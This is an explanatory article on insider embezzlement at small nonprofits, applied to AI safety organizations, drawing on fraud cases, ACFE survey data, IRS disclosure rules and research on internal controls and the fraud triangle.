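# Insider financial fraud and internal controls at small AI safety organizations

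## What is insider fraud, and what do small AI safety organizations look like?

Insider fraud, which investigators usually call occupational fraud, is the theft or misuse of an organization's money by the people who work for it or govern it. Charities have long suffered from it, and the methods have little to do with what a charity works on. AI safety organizations research how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, or advocate for rules that would do so. They face insider fraud for ordinary reasons, since many are only a few years old, employ a handful of people and depend on grants. Almost all the evidence on insider fraud comes from nonprofits and small employers in general, so it applies to AI safety organizations by analogy.

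The classic setting for insider fraud is an office where one trusted person enters the bills, pays them and then reconciles the bank account by comparing the bank's record of payments with the organization's own. The Fresno Arts Council, a California nonprofit, came close to this. Its operations manager, Suliana Caldwell, kept the books, controlled the bank accounts and ran payroll, according to Fresnoland, a local news site. She also prepared the financial updates for the executive director, the board, and the city and county governments. Federal prosecutors dated her first unauthorized withdrawals to 2022. She took far more after the city chose the council to hand out arts grants from a local tax, which brought in $9.4 million in August 2023 and $5.7 million in October 2024. She falsified the financial reports to hide the loss.

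Fresnoland put the total at $1.82 million, in more than 300 transfers over at least three years and nine months. The transfers averaged about $6,000, an amount that could pass for an ordinary bill at an organization handling millions. Anyone else who regularly compared the bank statements with the books would have had a good chance of noticing, but Caldwell controlled both.

In August 2026, a judge sentenced her to 33 months in federal prison, according to ABC30's *Former Fresno Arts Council manager sentenced to nearly 3 years for embezzlement* (2026). Lopez (2026) reported in *Fresno sues Arts Council, board members over $1.5M Measure P loss* that the city was suing the Arts Council, its chief executive and its board members over the missing tax money. The council calls the suit meritless.

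### What counts as insider fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that trains and certifies fraud investigators, runs the largest regular survey of insider fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. The same idea applies to a volunteer treasurer who signs the checks, although "employer" is not quite the right word in that case. The survey covers 2,402 cases that certified examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, at employers of every kind. Its percentages are therefore shares of the frauds that were found and investigated, not estimates of how likely a particular organization is to have a thief on its staff.

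ACFE sorts the cases into three categories. Asset misappropriation, which occurred in 90% of cases, is theft or misuse of what the organization owns. Examples include Caldwell's transfers, padded expense claims and invoices from shell companies.

Corruption, which occurs in 45% of cases, is the misuse of influence over a business decision for private gain, such as through a bribe or a conflict of interest. The former chief operating officer of the fundraising arm of Jackson Health System, in Florida, took kickbacks from a vendor and submitted fraudulent invoices. She misappropriated about $7 million over a decade, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How to protect nonprofits from hidden fraud risks*. Corruption can also look much more innocent and involve no bribe, as when a director steers a research contract to a spouse's firm without telling the board about the connection.

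Financial statement fraud is a deliberate misstatement or omission in the accounts. It makes up only 6% of cases, but its median loss is $1 million, compared with $100,000 for asset misappropriation. At a nonprofit, the motive may be to win grants. Leaders can make the program a donor is considering look cheap to run by charging its costs to another program.

The shares add up to more than 100% because 38% of the cases involved more than one branch. Caldwell's falsified reports arguably also meet ACFE's definition of financial statement fraud, although their purpose was to conceal a theft.

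Several other kinds of loss can look like insider fraud in the accounts. In an outside scam, a criminal might pose by email as the executive director and ask a colleague to wire money. A colleague who is fooled into sending it has made a mistake and gained nothing. If the colleague knowingly helped the criminal, the same payment is insider fraud. Some precautions, such as requiring a second person to approve every wire, help prevent both.

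Waste is money that the organization spent badly but with proper authority. An overpriced staff retreat is waste if the board knew what it was buying, but it becomes fraud if the director hid the cost of a family holiday in the invoice.

Organizations that fund research commonly worry about grantees who fail to deliver, but this is also different from insider fraud. Honest research often fails, and a grantee who worked for a year and found nothing has not stolen the money. A grantee who spent the grant on a car has misused it, but as an outsider, without a job at the organization to abuse.

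Insiders can also use a nonprofit to defraud someone else. The founder of the Minnesota nonprofit Feeding Our Future and a restaurant owner took about $250 million from a federal child nutrition program. The money belonged to the government, and controls designed to protect a charity from its own staff would not necessarily have prevented this fraud.

### Controls that prevent and controls that detect

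An internal control is a procedure that makes error or theft harder to commit or easier to find. Graduate School USA's *Understanding Internal Control Standards in Federal Government*, a training text for government auditors, cautions that controls can give reasonable but never absolute assurance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes the best-known American framework for internal control, and nonprofits may adopt it. The current edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasizes preventive controls, which act before the money leaves. Requiring a second person to approve each payment before the bank releases it is a preventive control. Detective controls, such as a monthly bank reconciliation, act afterwards.

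A case in Dallas shows why an organization needs both preventive and detective controls. As a preventive control, the Child and Family Guidance Center, a mental health charity, required its president or treasurer to sign larger checks. Its chief financial officer, Jeffrey Keehn, avoided this rule by writing checks for less than $10,000, which was below its threshold. He also forged other executives' signatures and recorded the checks in the accounting software as payments to medical providers and vendors. CFO Dive reported that he embezzled over $2 million between September 2016 and January 2023, which would take more than 200 checks of that size. If someone else had reviewed the cleared checks, a simple detective control, that person could have noticed the fraud at any of them.

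Blue Avocado's *Five Internal Controls for the Very Small Nonprofit* recommends regular bank reconciliation for the same reason. Embezzlers usually steal more than once, so reconciling regularly keeps a theft from running for long. Ideally, someone other than the bookkeeper does the reconciliation, starting from an unopened bank statement.

Segregation of duties is the accounting principle that different people should authorize payments, have custody of the money, record transactions, and reconcile the records with the bank, so that no one person can both steal and hide the theft. An organization with too few staff to divide these jobs fully can make up for the missing division with a compensating control, which is a check by someone outside the process. An executive can still override either control by using their authority to bypass it.

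Hiring an outside bookkeeping firm is not a sufficient control either. Journal of Accountancy warns that outsourcing can give nonprofits a false sense that their controls work. If a bookkeeper records whatever the director sends over, any false information from the director ends up in the books.

### Audit, review and compilation

A nonprofit can also hire an independent accountant to report on its annual financial statements. Accountants offer three levels of service, and people outside the profession tend to call all three "an audit".

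| Service | What the accountant does | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Arranges management's figures into financial statements without testing them | None |
| Review | Questions management and looks for figures that do not fit together, such as travel costs that doubled while the staff stayed the same size | Limited |
| Audit | Tests transactions against documents, checks balances with outside evidence, considers the controls, and gives a formal opinion | Reasonable |

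In a compilation, the accountant would generally have taken Caldwell's figures as she supplied them. An auditor checks much more, but gives an opinion only on whether the statements are free of *material* misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, and auditors may never look at items too small to meet that threshold.

An audit can also uncover only a small part of a theft. Joya Kinney, the bookkeeper of a private school in Nebraska, both handled the school's funds and made the accounting entries. In May 2023 an outside auditor reported inconsistencies, including four cash withdrawals of $10,000 each, and Kinney admitted to the withdrawals. The FBI then traced losses of about $452,000 back to March 2016, according to *Bellevue Woman Sentenced to Nine Months for Embezzlement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nebraska, 2025).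 The four withdrawals were about 9% of that total. The audit did end the theft, but only after seven years.

### When a US nonprofit must disclose a theft

Most US nonprofits file a public annual return with the IRS. Most of those with gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000 must file the full version, Form 990, according to Tax990's *Form 990 Filing Instructions for 2025* (2026). Many smaller organizations can file a shorter return that omits the full form's governance questions.

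One of those questions concerns theft. Under the instructions of the IRS, the US tax authority, an organization must answer "yes" if it became aware during the year of a "significant diversion" of its assets, even if the diversion happened years earlier. A diversion is any unauthorized use of the assets, including embezzlement. It is significant if all the diversions discovered that year add up to more than the *smallest* of these amounts:

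- 5% of the organization's gross receipts for the year
- 5% of its total assets at the end of the year
- $250,000

The $250,000 threshold applies only to organizations with more than $5 million in both receipts and assets. For smaller organizations, one of the percentage thresholds is lower and applies instead. The organization must count the gross loss, so a diversion is still reportable even if the thief pays everything back. It must then describe what happened, how much went missing and what it did in response, without naming the person responsible.

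"Diversion" and "insider fraud" only partly overlap. The IRS also counts diversions by contractors, by grantees who misuse their grants, and by strangers, so a nonprofit that lost money to an email scammer may have to report it on the same line as one whose treasurer stole from it. Anyone who counts insider thefts from these returns has to read the explanations, and will still miss small thefts, because nonprofits need not report those below the limit.

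### The organizations

In 2025, a little over a hundred organizations and teams worked on AI safety. Together they had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. The median technical research group had five people, and the median group in policy, governance or advocacy had eight. Nearly two-thirds of the technical groups and about half of the others were founded in 2022 or later.

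METR, which measures what AI models can do and is among the larger independent groups, had about 31 people. Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, had about 10. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behavior to the public and policymakers, had about 6. All three are US nonprofits. Outside estimates like these can be far off. One estimate gave 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, while a member of the center thought 18 was closer.

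AI safety organizations take different legal forms, which affect who handles their money. Some of the hundred-odd organizations are companies, such as the interpretability startup Goodfire, and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A research group inside a university usually spends through the university's finance office, where people outside the group check the paperwork. Other projects have no charitable status of their own and rely on a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that receives and administers their money. The small independent nonprofit, with its own bank account and login, is the form that resembles the Fresno case.

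In a team of five, a full-time finance officer would be a fifth of the staff. The director probably handles the finances instead, or an operations lead who also handles hiring, visas and the office lease, perhaps with an outside bookkeeper for a few hours a month. This is an inference, since headcounts don't record who does the finances. Journal of Accountancy describes the same pattern in nonprofits generally, where one person often has significant control over both operations and finance.

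A small research or policy group spends most of its money on people, so its budget depends mostly on headcount. Suppose a five-person nonprofit spends $200,000 a year per person with all costs included (a round figure for illustration, since pay in the field varies widely). If its receipts match its spending, it takes in $1 million a year, and 5% of that is $50,000. If it ends the year with $400,000 in total assets, the limit for disclosure drops to 5% of those assets, or $20,000. It would take four transfers of the average size in Fresno to exceed that limit.

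If the same five people worked under a large fiscal sponsor, the sponsor would file the return, and the limits would apply to the sponsor's own receipts and assets. A sponsor with more than $5 million of each would have to disclose a theft only if it exceeded $250,000. Someone could steal a quarter of the project's annual budget without the theft appearing on any public return, unless the sponsor discovered other diversions in the same year.

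## Do small nonprofits lose more to fraud than other organizations?

The evidence supports saying that small nonprofits lose more to fraud only in the sense that each theft takes a larger share of their budget. Nonprofits as a group lose fewer dollars per case than companies do. Nobody has shown that insiders steal from small nonprofits more often than from other organizations, and the available counts are too rough to settle the question.

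The broader claim is still common. *Nonprofits and Embezzlement* (2012), a briefing by the insurer Munich Re, calls the nonprofit sector "more susceptible to fraud than many for-profit enterprises". None of the figures below are specific to AI safety organizations.

### How ACFE collects its cases

The best data on the size of losses come from ACFE's 2026 survey. Between July and September 2025, ACFE used an online questionnaire to ask certified fraud examiners about the largest insider fraud each had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, of which it could use 2,402. It kept a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

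The survey covers only organizations that had fraud, so it cannot show what share of nonprofits experience it. Nonprofits made up 10% of the cases, against 44% for private companies, 25% for public companies and 16% for government bodies. ACFE calls nonprofits the "least victimized" organizations in the study, but 10% is a low share only if nonprofits make up more than 10% of the organizations that examiners work for. ACFE warns that its breakdown by industry only reflects which cases examiners submitted, and the same is true of its breakdown by type of organization.

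The way ACFE gathers cases also affects the dollar figures. About 59% of the examiners work in-house for a single employer, and a nonprofit with five staff does not employ a fraud examiner. It might hire one after discovering a theft, but probably only if the theft was large enough to justify the fee. Small thefts from small organizations therefore tend to be missing from the data, which raises the typical loss recorded for those organizations.

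The data on large organizations have a different bias. An in-house examiner at a big company may handle dozens of frauds and describe only the largest, which would raise the typical reported loss. In the previous two years, 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases. It isn't clear which bias is stronger, so small differences between size groups mean little.

### Losses by type and size

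The table shows the losses ACFE reported for the main types of organization and for each size group. A quarter of cases involved losses below the lower quartile, and a quarter involved losses above the upper quartile. ACFE capped the most extreme losses before calculating the means.

| Victim | Median | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Mean | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $69,000 | $15,000 | $175,000 | $474,000 | 210 |
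| Government | $110,000 | $18,000 | $876,000 | $2,061,000 | 336 |
| Private company | $120,000 | $25,000 | $601,000 | $1,419,000 | 932 |
| Public company | $140,000 | $30,000 | $750,000 | $1,546,000 | 537 |
| Under 100 employees | $126,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 | $1,307,000 | 459 |
| 100–999 employees | $110,000 | $20,000 | $570,000 | $1,637,000 | 493 |
| 1,000–9,999 employees | $100,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1,456,000 | 622 |
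| 10,000 or more employees | $123,000 | $25,000 | $900,000 | $1,522,000 | 535 |

Nonprofits lost less than other types of organization on every measure. Their median loss was about half that of public companies, and the gap is wider among the big cases. A quarter of nonprofit cases cost more than $175,000, compared with $601,000 for private companies. Secondhand accounts of these figures are not always reliable. The *2026 Nonprofit Fraud Report* (2026), from the accounting firm Brady Ware, for example, gives the nonprofit median as $60,000.

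The evidence that small organizations lose more is weak. ACFE lists among its key findings that organizations with fewer than 100 employees have the highest median loss, but that median is only $3,000 above that of the largest employers, and ACFE acknowledges that the medians do not vary significantly by size. The smallest organizations also have the lowest mean loss. When ACFE's cases are grouped by revenue instead of staff, organizations with less than $50 million have a lower median loss ($100,000) than those with $1 billion or more ($145,000).

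Small nonprofits belong to the organization type with the lowest median loss and the size group with the highest. ACFE's figures on victims do not separate small nonprofits from large ones, so they can't show whether type or size matters more. Holtfreter analyzed 128 nonprofit frauds from ACFE surveys covering 1997–98 and 2001–02. She found that smaller organizations tended to lose more dollars per fraud, according to *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015). This is the most direct evidence for the common claim, but the sample is small and more than twenty years old. It may also have the same bias as the current survey, if small charities called in an examiner only for large thefts.

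### Where "one-sixth of major embezzlements" comes from

Another statistic makes nonprofits look much more exposed. Harris and colleagues write in their introduction that about one-sixth of all major embezzlements occur in the nonprofit sector, citing an October 2013 *Washington Post* article. The *Post* took the figure from a study, according to *Preventing Fraud and Embezzlement in Your Nonprofit Organization* (2013), a guide by the law firm Venable. In the guide's version, the one-sixth covers nonprofits and religious organizations together, which puts them "second only to the financial services industry".

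The study was almost certainly the 2011 edition of Marquet International's annual report on US embezzlement cases. The firm's summary, *2011 Marquet Report on Embezzlement Released* (2012), gives the same fraction for the same combined group, out of 473 cases. Cascade Business News reported the exact share, 16.5%, which is about 78 cases, and said Marquet included only thefts of $100,000 or more.

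Nonprofits can rank behind financial services only by dollars lost, since financial firms had fewer cases, at 12.4%. According to Munich Re, nonprofits and religious organizations together lost $31.6 million of the nearly $355 million total. They had about 17% of the cases but only 9% of the losses. Their average loss was about $405,000, compared with about $750,000 across all of Marquet's cases. This agrees with ACFE's finding that nonprofits lose less per case.

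The one-sixth share was also unusually high for Marquet's own data. The share was about one-eighth in the next year's edition, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Major embezzlement cases on the rise*. *Marquet Report On Embezzlement* (2013), which pooled 2,110 cases from 2008 to 2012, put it at 12.3%. It came out in May 2013, five months before the *Post* article repeated the older, higher figure.

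A sector's share of fraud cases is informative only when compared with the sector's size. Munich Re reports that nonprofits employed about 10% of American workers in 2009. If nonprofits and religious organizations had 12.3% of the major embezzlements, they were at most slightly overrepresented, and perhaps not at all, because the 10% may not include everyone who works for a church.

Marquet could only compile thefts that somebody had detected and made public, and many victims keep quiet. In ACFE's 2026 survey, organizations referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. If nonprofits hide thefts more often than companies do, as Munich Re suspects, their share of the thefts in Marquet's data is too low. But a theft from a church or a charity probably makes the local news more easily than a theft from a plumbing company, which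 would make the share too high.

The one-sixth figure is therefore accurate for one firm's list of cases in one year, but it does not measure risk. It also covers nonprofits of every size. Munich Re's examples from the period include the Catholic Archdiocese of New York and a Goodwill affiliate in Missouri, which have little in common with a five-person research group.

### How often does it happen?

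To estimate a rate, researchers need to count the organizations without a theft as well as those with one. Form 990 makes this possible for US nonprofits because every organization that files the full return must answer a yes-or-no question about significant diversions of assets.

Harris and colleagues started with 1,177 "yes" answers that the *Post* had collected from returns filed between 2008 and 2012. They removed organizations that were not charities, incomplete records, and 53 charities that had ticked the box by mistake, mostly after selling or transferring property to another charity. This left 764 diversions, 189 of them in fiscal year 2010. Arnsberger estimated in an IRS statistical article, *Nonprofit Charitable Organizations, 2010*, that charities filed 186,417 full returns for that tax year. With 189 diversions, that is about one disclosed diversion for every 1,000 charities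 in a year.

Half of the 764 charities blamed the fraud on an insider, 12% blamed an outsider, and the rest did not say who was responsible.

The true rate of insider theft is still probably well above one in 1,000. Charities cannot disclose thefts they haven't discovered, and many thefts fall below the disclosure limits. Some charities also fail to disclose thefts that they should. Harris and colleagues cite a study of nonprofit frauds in the news, which found that 10% of the cases had not been properly reported to the IRS. Carelessness may explain part of this, since *An Investigation of Nonprofit Reporting of Significant Diversions of Assets* found that people who read the form's instructions were more likely to disclose a theft.

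In these returns, small charities seem to disclose diversions roughly in proportion to their numbers. About 52% of the 764 diversions were at charities with annual budgets under $1 million, and charities with less than $1 million in assets filed about 56% of the full returns for 2010. The comparison is loose because budgets and assets are different measures.

The disclosure rules should push the small charities' share up. A charity with $500,000 in receipts must disclose any theft above $25,000, and sometimes less, while a very large charity can leave out a theft of $250,000. PBS NewsHour incorrectly told its viewers that each nonprofit in the *Post*'s count had acknowledged losing at least $250,000. If thefts of a given size were equally common everywhere, small charities would disclose more of them. Small charities don't stand out, which is evidence against the idea that insiders steal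 from them more often, but only mild evidence, because they have fewer controls and may discover fewer of their thefts.

Surveys that ask organizations directly about fraud avoid the disclosure limits. Most churches do not file Form 990, but in a survey by the Christian publisher LifeWay, 9% of pastors said that someone had embezzled funds from their church (Christianity Today, 2017). The share was 6% at churches with 100 to 249 members and 12% at churches with 250 or more. The higher share at larger churches is the opposite of what the common claim predicts, but it isn't surprising, since they have more money and more people handling it.

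The 9% covers any past theft the pastor knows about, so it is hard to compare with an annual rate. If pastors' knowledge goes back twenty years on average (an assumption for illustration), the annual rate is a little under 0.5%. That is several times the rate of disclosed diversions among charities, and it excludes thefts the pastor never heard about.

A British survey found much higher numbers. The accounting firm BDO and the Fraud Advisory Panel, a UK anti-fraud charity, asked charity leaders about the previous 12 months. BDO's *Charities expect fraud threat to increase this year, survey finds* (2026) says 34% reported fraud or attempted fraud, and 38% of the perpetrators were insiders. Civil Society's *Internal charity fraud risk remains a ‘significant concern’, survey finds* (2026) gives the sample size as 164 charities, so about 56 reported a fraud or an attempt. If insiders were behind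 38% of these, about 21 charities, or 13% of the sample, had an insider case.

The British figure includes failed attempts and frauds of any size, so it should be higher than the American ones. It may also be inflated, because a charity that has just had a fraud has more reason to answer a survey about fraud. It is weak evidence about small charities, since only one respondent in six had an annual income below £1 million, according to Charity Times' *Fraud rates fall but fears of an increase in cyber attacks persist*.

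The estimates range from 0.1% to about 13% a year, depending largely on what the researchers counted. A small nonprofit can't reliably estimate its own risk from them.

### Do organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud?

ACFE also estimates that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. This figure is the opinion of the examiners who answered the survey, and ACFE did not calculate it from the 2,402 cases. ACFE multiplies the 5% by the world's economic output to get more than $5.5 trillion in annual losses. Examiners know a lot about how fraud works, but they spend their careers at organizations that have had a fraud, so they are poorly placed to judge the average loss across all organizations.

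Brady Ware applies ACFE's estimate to nonprofits, writing that they lose roughly 5% of their annual operating budget to insider fraud. The estimate is for organizations in general, and ACFE's report gives no separate figure for nonprofits.

Tax returns provide a rough check. Lois Lerner, who then directed the IRS office that oversees nonprofits, said in *Prepared Remarks of Lois Lerner* (2012) that 285 organizations had reported a significant diversion in 2009, for a total of roughly $170 million. Charities alone took in about $1.6 trillion in 2010, according to Arnsberger, so the reported diversions came to about 0.01% of one year's revenue. A 5% loss would have been about $80 billion.

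The reported total is certainly too low, because many organizations do not state how much they lost. Only 319 of the 764 charities that Harris and colleagues studied gave a dollar figure or a range. But for the 5% estimate to hold for charities, more than 99% of the money lost would have to be missing from the returns. Some losses are surely missing, since many frauds are small or never discovered. Still, the 5% is a guess, and a nonprofit should not treat it as a measured figure in a budget or risk assessment.

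### What a loss does to a small budget

Fraud affects small nonprofits disproportionately in the sense that the same dollar loss is a larger share of their budgets. The median nonprofit loss of $69,000 is 6.9% of a $1 million budget but 0.07% of a $100 million budget. ACFE notes that small organizations in general lose similar dollar amounts to large ones, so their losses are probably a much larger share of revenue.

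For the five-person nonprofit from the previous section, which spends $200,000 a year per person, a $69,000 theft would cost about four months of one person's work. A $175,000 theft, the upper quartile for nonprofits, would take 17.5% of its annual budget, or most of the funding for one position for a year. These estimates assume that a small nonprofit loses as much as a typical nonprofit in ACFE's survey. It could lose less, because it has less money to steal, or more, if Holtfreter's result still holds.

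This doesn't mean that small nonprofits lose a larger share of their money on average. Suppose every employee is equally likely to steal and each theft costs $69,000. An organization with 500 staff and a $100 million budget would have a hundred times as many thefts as the five-person nonprofit, but each would take a hundredth as much of its budget. Over many years, both would lose the same fraction of their budgets. The large organization would lose a small share of its budget in most years, while the small one would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a large share.

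The average annual cost depends mostly on how often thefts happen, which is the least certain number. If one nonprofit in 1,000 has a $69,000 theft each year, the average cost is $69 per nonprofit per year. At one in 100 it is $690, and at one in ten it is $6,900. A cost of $69 would hardly justify an hour of a director's time, while $6,900 would pay for a lot of outside bookkeeping.

However, a single small nonprofit cannot spread a theft over hundreds of other organizations or decades of operation, and it still has to pay its staff in the year the money disappears. The five-person nonprofit had $400,000 in assets at the end of the year, which would cover less than five months of spending even if all of it were cash. A median theft would take about 17% of those assets, and one at the upper quartile would take 44%, leaving enough for less than three months.

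## Why are small, mission-driven organizations exposed?

Small organizations are exposed to insider fraud mainly because they have few controls, so one person can often move money without anyone else checking. Survey data clearly show this lack of controls. Other explanations, such as the absence of owners or the trust that comes with a shared mission, are plausible but supported mostly by argument rather than data.

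### The fraud triangle

The standard explanation of insider fraud is the fraud triangle, the theory that a trusted person steals when pressure and opportunity coincide with a rationalization that makes the theft seem acceptable. The criminologist Donald Cressey set out the theory in *Other People's Money* (1953), drawing partly on interviews with offenders in prison. *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (Tickner and Button, 2021) reports that he never used the term "fraud triangle" and that two of his three elements grew out of earlier work by Svend Riemer.

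Cressey understood pressure narrowly, as a "non-shareable problem" that people feel they can't tell anyone about. Later versions of the theory count any incentive to steal as pressure.

The operations manager who pays the bills at a ten-person research nonprofit might be under financial pressure from credit card debt, or from a job that ends in June unless a grant comes through. An employee of a large company could ask the payroll department for an advance, but this manager would have to ask the director, who may also be a friend, and might be too embarrassed to do it.

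The manager has the opportunity to steal because they have the bank login, a debit card and the accounting software, while the director only glances at the monthly total. They might rationalize the theft by calling the first transfer a loan, or by feeling that the organization owes them something for turning down a technology salary to work there. *Beyond the Fraud Triangle* (Schuchter and Levi, 2015) lists "nobody will get hurt" and "the company can afford it" among the usual excuses, and both are easy to believe when the money comes from a billionaire.

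An organization can change opportunity more directly than the other two elements. Pressure is hard to spot from outside. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 39% of perpetrators were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties, but the survey has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom are also short of money. Investigators saw another warning sign, an unwillingness to share duties, in 12% of cases. This sign means very little at a ten-person nonprofit, where there may be nobody to share duties with. Criminal record checks don't help much either, since 88% of perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge.

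### How well does the theory hold up?

The triangle is well supported as a description of known frauds, but much less so as a way to predict who will steal. Homer (2020), in *Testing the fraud triangle*, reviewed 33 empirical studies that applied all three elements, of which 27 found support for all three and 32 for at least one. She included only papers that used the term "fraud triangle", so the review may have missed research that explained fraud in other ways.

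Results from interviews with offenders are more mixed. *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) repeated Cressey's approach with 25 men in US federal prison for crimes they committed at work. About half of them didn't mention a non-shareable problem, but the evidence for rationalization was strong.

Schuchter and Levi interviewed 13 convicted white-collar offenders in Switzerland and Austria, most of them senior people at large organizations. Some said they had felt no pressure and had needed no rationalization, because they hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong. By their own account, then, opportunity alone was enough. It's hard to know how far to believe this, since convicted fraudsters have a reason to claim they didn't know they were doing wrong. Schuchter and Levi acknowledge that offenders may adjust their stories for the listener.

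These interviews bear on a practical question, which is whether removing one element is enough to stop a fraud. Some researchers treat the elements as if they multiply:

fraud risk = pressure × opportunity × rationalization

Some researchers multiply motive, opportunity and rationalization, so if any of them is zero, the risk of fraud is zero. On this view, a nonprofit whose staff would never rationalize a theft is safe even with no controls. Other researchers add the elements, so a strong motive can make up for a weak rationalization. Schuchter and Levi reject the multiplying version because some offenders reported opportunity alone. Neither formula is much use for calculation because nobody has a good way to measure rationalization.

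Interviews with thieves can show that they had debts, but not how many people with the same debts and the same bank login stayed honest. Most people in that position probably do, and Schuchter and Levi note that few opportunities for fraud are exploited. The triangle is therefore most useful as a checklist. A director who uses it to guess which colleague is a thief will usually be wrong.

### Nobody owns the surplus

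Economists have a separate argument for why nonprofits in particular might be exposed. It starts from the nondistribution constraint, the rule that defines a nonprofit by forbidding it from paying profits to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this rule explains why nonprofits exist. Donors often can't check what their money bought, so they prefer an organization whose managers gain less by cheating them.

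But the same rule means that a nonprofit has no owners. A company's shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after the bills are paid, so if someone steals $10,000 from the company, the shareholders bear the loss and have a reason to look for it. Nonprofits by definition have no such claimants, as Hubbard notes in a chapter on nonprofit finance. When money is stolen from a research group, some research doesn't happen, and nobody can identify what was lost.

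*Agents Without Principals*, a law review article, similarly argues that a nonprofit can become inefficient without shareholders demanding profits. Outsiders also have difficulty intervening. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes weak oversight partly to strict standing rules, which limit who may take a charity to court.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organizations whose decision-makers don't bear the financial risk, including nonprofits, survive by dividing up decisions. Some people propose and carry out a decision, and others approve it and monitor the result.

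A ten-person nonprofit often lacks this division. The director may choose a contractor, approve the contract, sign the payment and then report the results to the board. If Fama and Jensen are right, the absence of owners is a manageable problem for a large charity with a working board and finance committee, but a more serious one for a small group whose director does all of these jobs.

The loss data don't obviously support the ownership argument. If owners were much better at catching theft, private companies should lose less per case than nonprofits, but in ACFE's survey they lose more. The comparison is imperfect because companies may have more money to steal. Owners can also commit fraud themselves, and owners and executives together committed 16% of the frauds in the survey.

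### The gap in controls

The gap in controls between small and large organizations is much easier to document. ACFE asked which of 18 controls each victim organization had in place when the fraud happened. Every control was less common at organizations with fewer than 100 employees than at larger ones. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Control | Under 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
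| Code of conduct | 57% | 95% |
| External audit of financial statements | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Fraud training for employees | 25% | 77% |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% |

The hotline gap is the largest of the 18, at 61 percentage points, but it may matter less than it seems to for a very small team. In an office of ten, a colleague could probably guess who had made an anonymous report, and a report that goes to the director is no use if the director is the thief.

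The gap in management review seems more worrying. Some of the other controls are expensive, but this one mostly takes a manager's time to look over the transactions, and 59% of the small organizations still didn't have it.

These figures describe fraud victims of every type, not small organizations in general. The small group also includes organizations with up to 99 employees, so a nonprofit with ten staff probably has fewer controls than the table suggests.

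ACFE also asked the examiners to name the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. The examiners made these judgments after the fact, when a missing control is easy to see.

It's a little surprising that such a large gap in controls doesn't come with a large gap in median losses. Small organizations may have less money to steal, or people in a small office may notice things that a large company needs a formal system to catch. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

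### Which charities report weak controls?

The best evidence on charities specifically comes from *The Causes and Consequences of Internal Control Problems in Nonprofit Organizations* (Petrovits, Shakespeare and Shih, 2011), which covers 27,495 American public charities between 1999 and 2007. Charities were more likely to report a control problem if they were smaller, growing, more complex or in poor financial health.

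The finding is relevant to many AI safety organizations because they are both small and growing. However, "smaller" here means smaller than the other charities in the sample, so a "smaller" charity could still have far more than ten people. The finding is also about control problems rather than theft.

Petrovits and colleagues also found that charities that disclosed weak controls later received less donor support, even after adjusting for their current level of support. The donors' response is reasonable, but it gives charities a reason not to look very hard for problems.

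There is only thin evidence that pressure to keep overhead low causes weak controls, though people often blame it. Directors may well skimp on bookkeeping because it counts as overhead and donors like to see their money go to programs. But *Internal Controls and Operational Performance of Nonprofit Organizations* found that nonprofits with control deficiencies reported by auditors had smaller surpluses and spent a *lower* share of their money on charitable programs. If skimping on overhead were the main cause of weak controls, you'd expect that share to be higher. Perhaps badly run organizations are bad at several things at once, but the study found only an association, so it doesn't show what causes what.

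### Does a shared mission breed misplaced trust?

A shared mission could make theft easier. People who work for a cause tend to assume that their colleagues care about it too and therefore wouldn't steal from it. So they check less, and they avoid asking for receipts because it starts to feel like an accusation. A thief can then escape scrutiny by seeming committed to the cause, which is easy to do.

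The magazine Strategic Finance lists organizational culture among the reasons nonprofits may be at higher risk, along with volunteer board members who know little about finance, directors who lack financial skills, and a single person who runs the finances day to day with little oversight.

The opposite argument is that a mission attracts honest people, because someone who mainly wants money has better places to look than a small charity. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that an organization's purpose can replace monitoring by owners. Staff who believe in the work have their own reason to object when someone wastes or steals the money.

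Hansmann's theory also suggests that nonprofits should be more trustworthy than companies, since their managers gain less from cheating. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that they generally are not. These arguments are all mainly theoretical. The low median loss at nonprofits could equally well mean that their staff are more honest or that they have less to steal.

There is some indirect evidence that trust increases losses from fraud. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator had worked at the organization for less than a year and $200,000 when they had worked there for more than ten years. People may check long-serving colleagues less, though such colleagues also tend to be more senior and have access to more money. Being young doesn't protect an organization much, since 55% of perpetrators had been at their organization for five years or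 less.

Both arguments about mission could be true at once. Suppose 2% of staff at an ordinary office would steal $3,000 a month, and it takes ten months to catch them. The expected loss is $600 per employee. Now suppose a mission-driven office attracts half as many thieves, but trust doubles the time it takes to catch them. The expected loss is still $600. These numbers are invented, but when checks are missing, a more honest staff lowers the expected loss only if the share of thieves falls by a larger factor than the detection time grows.

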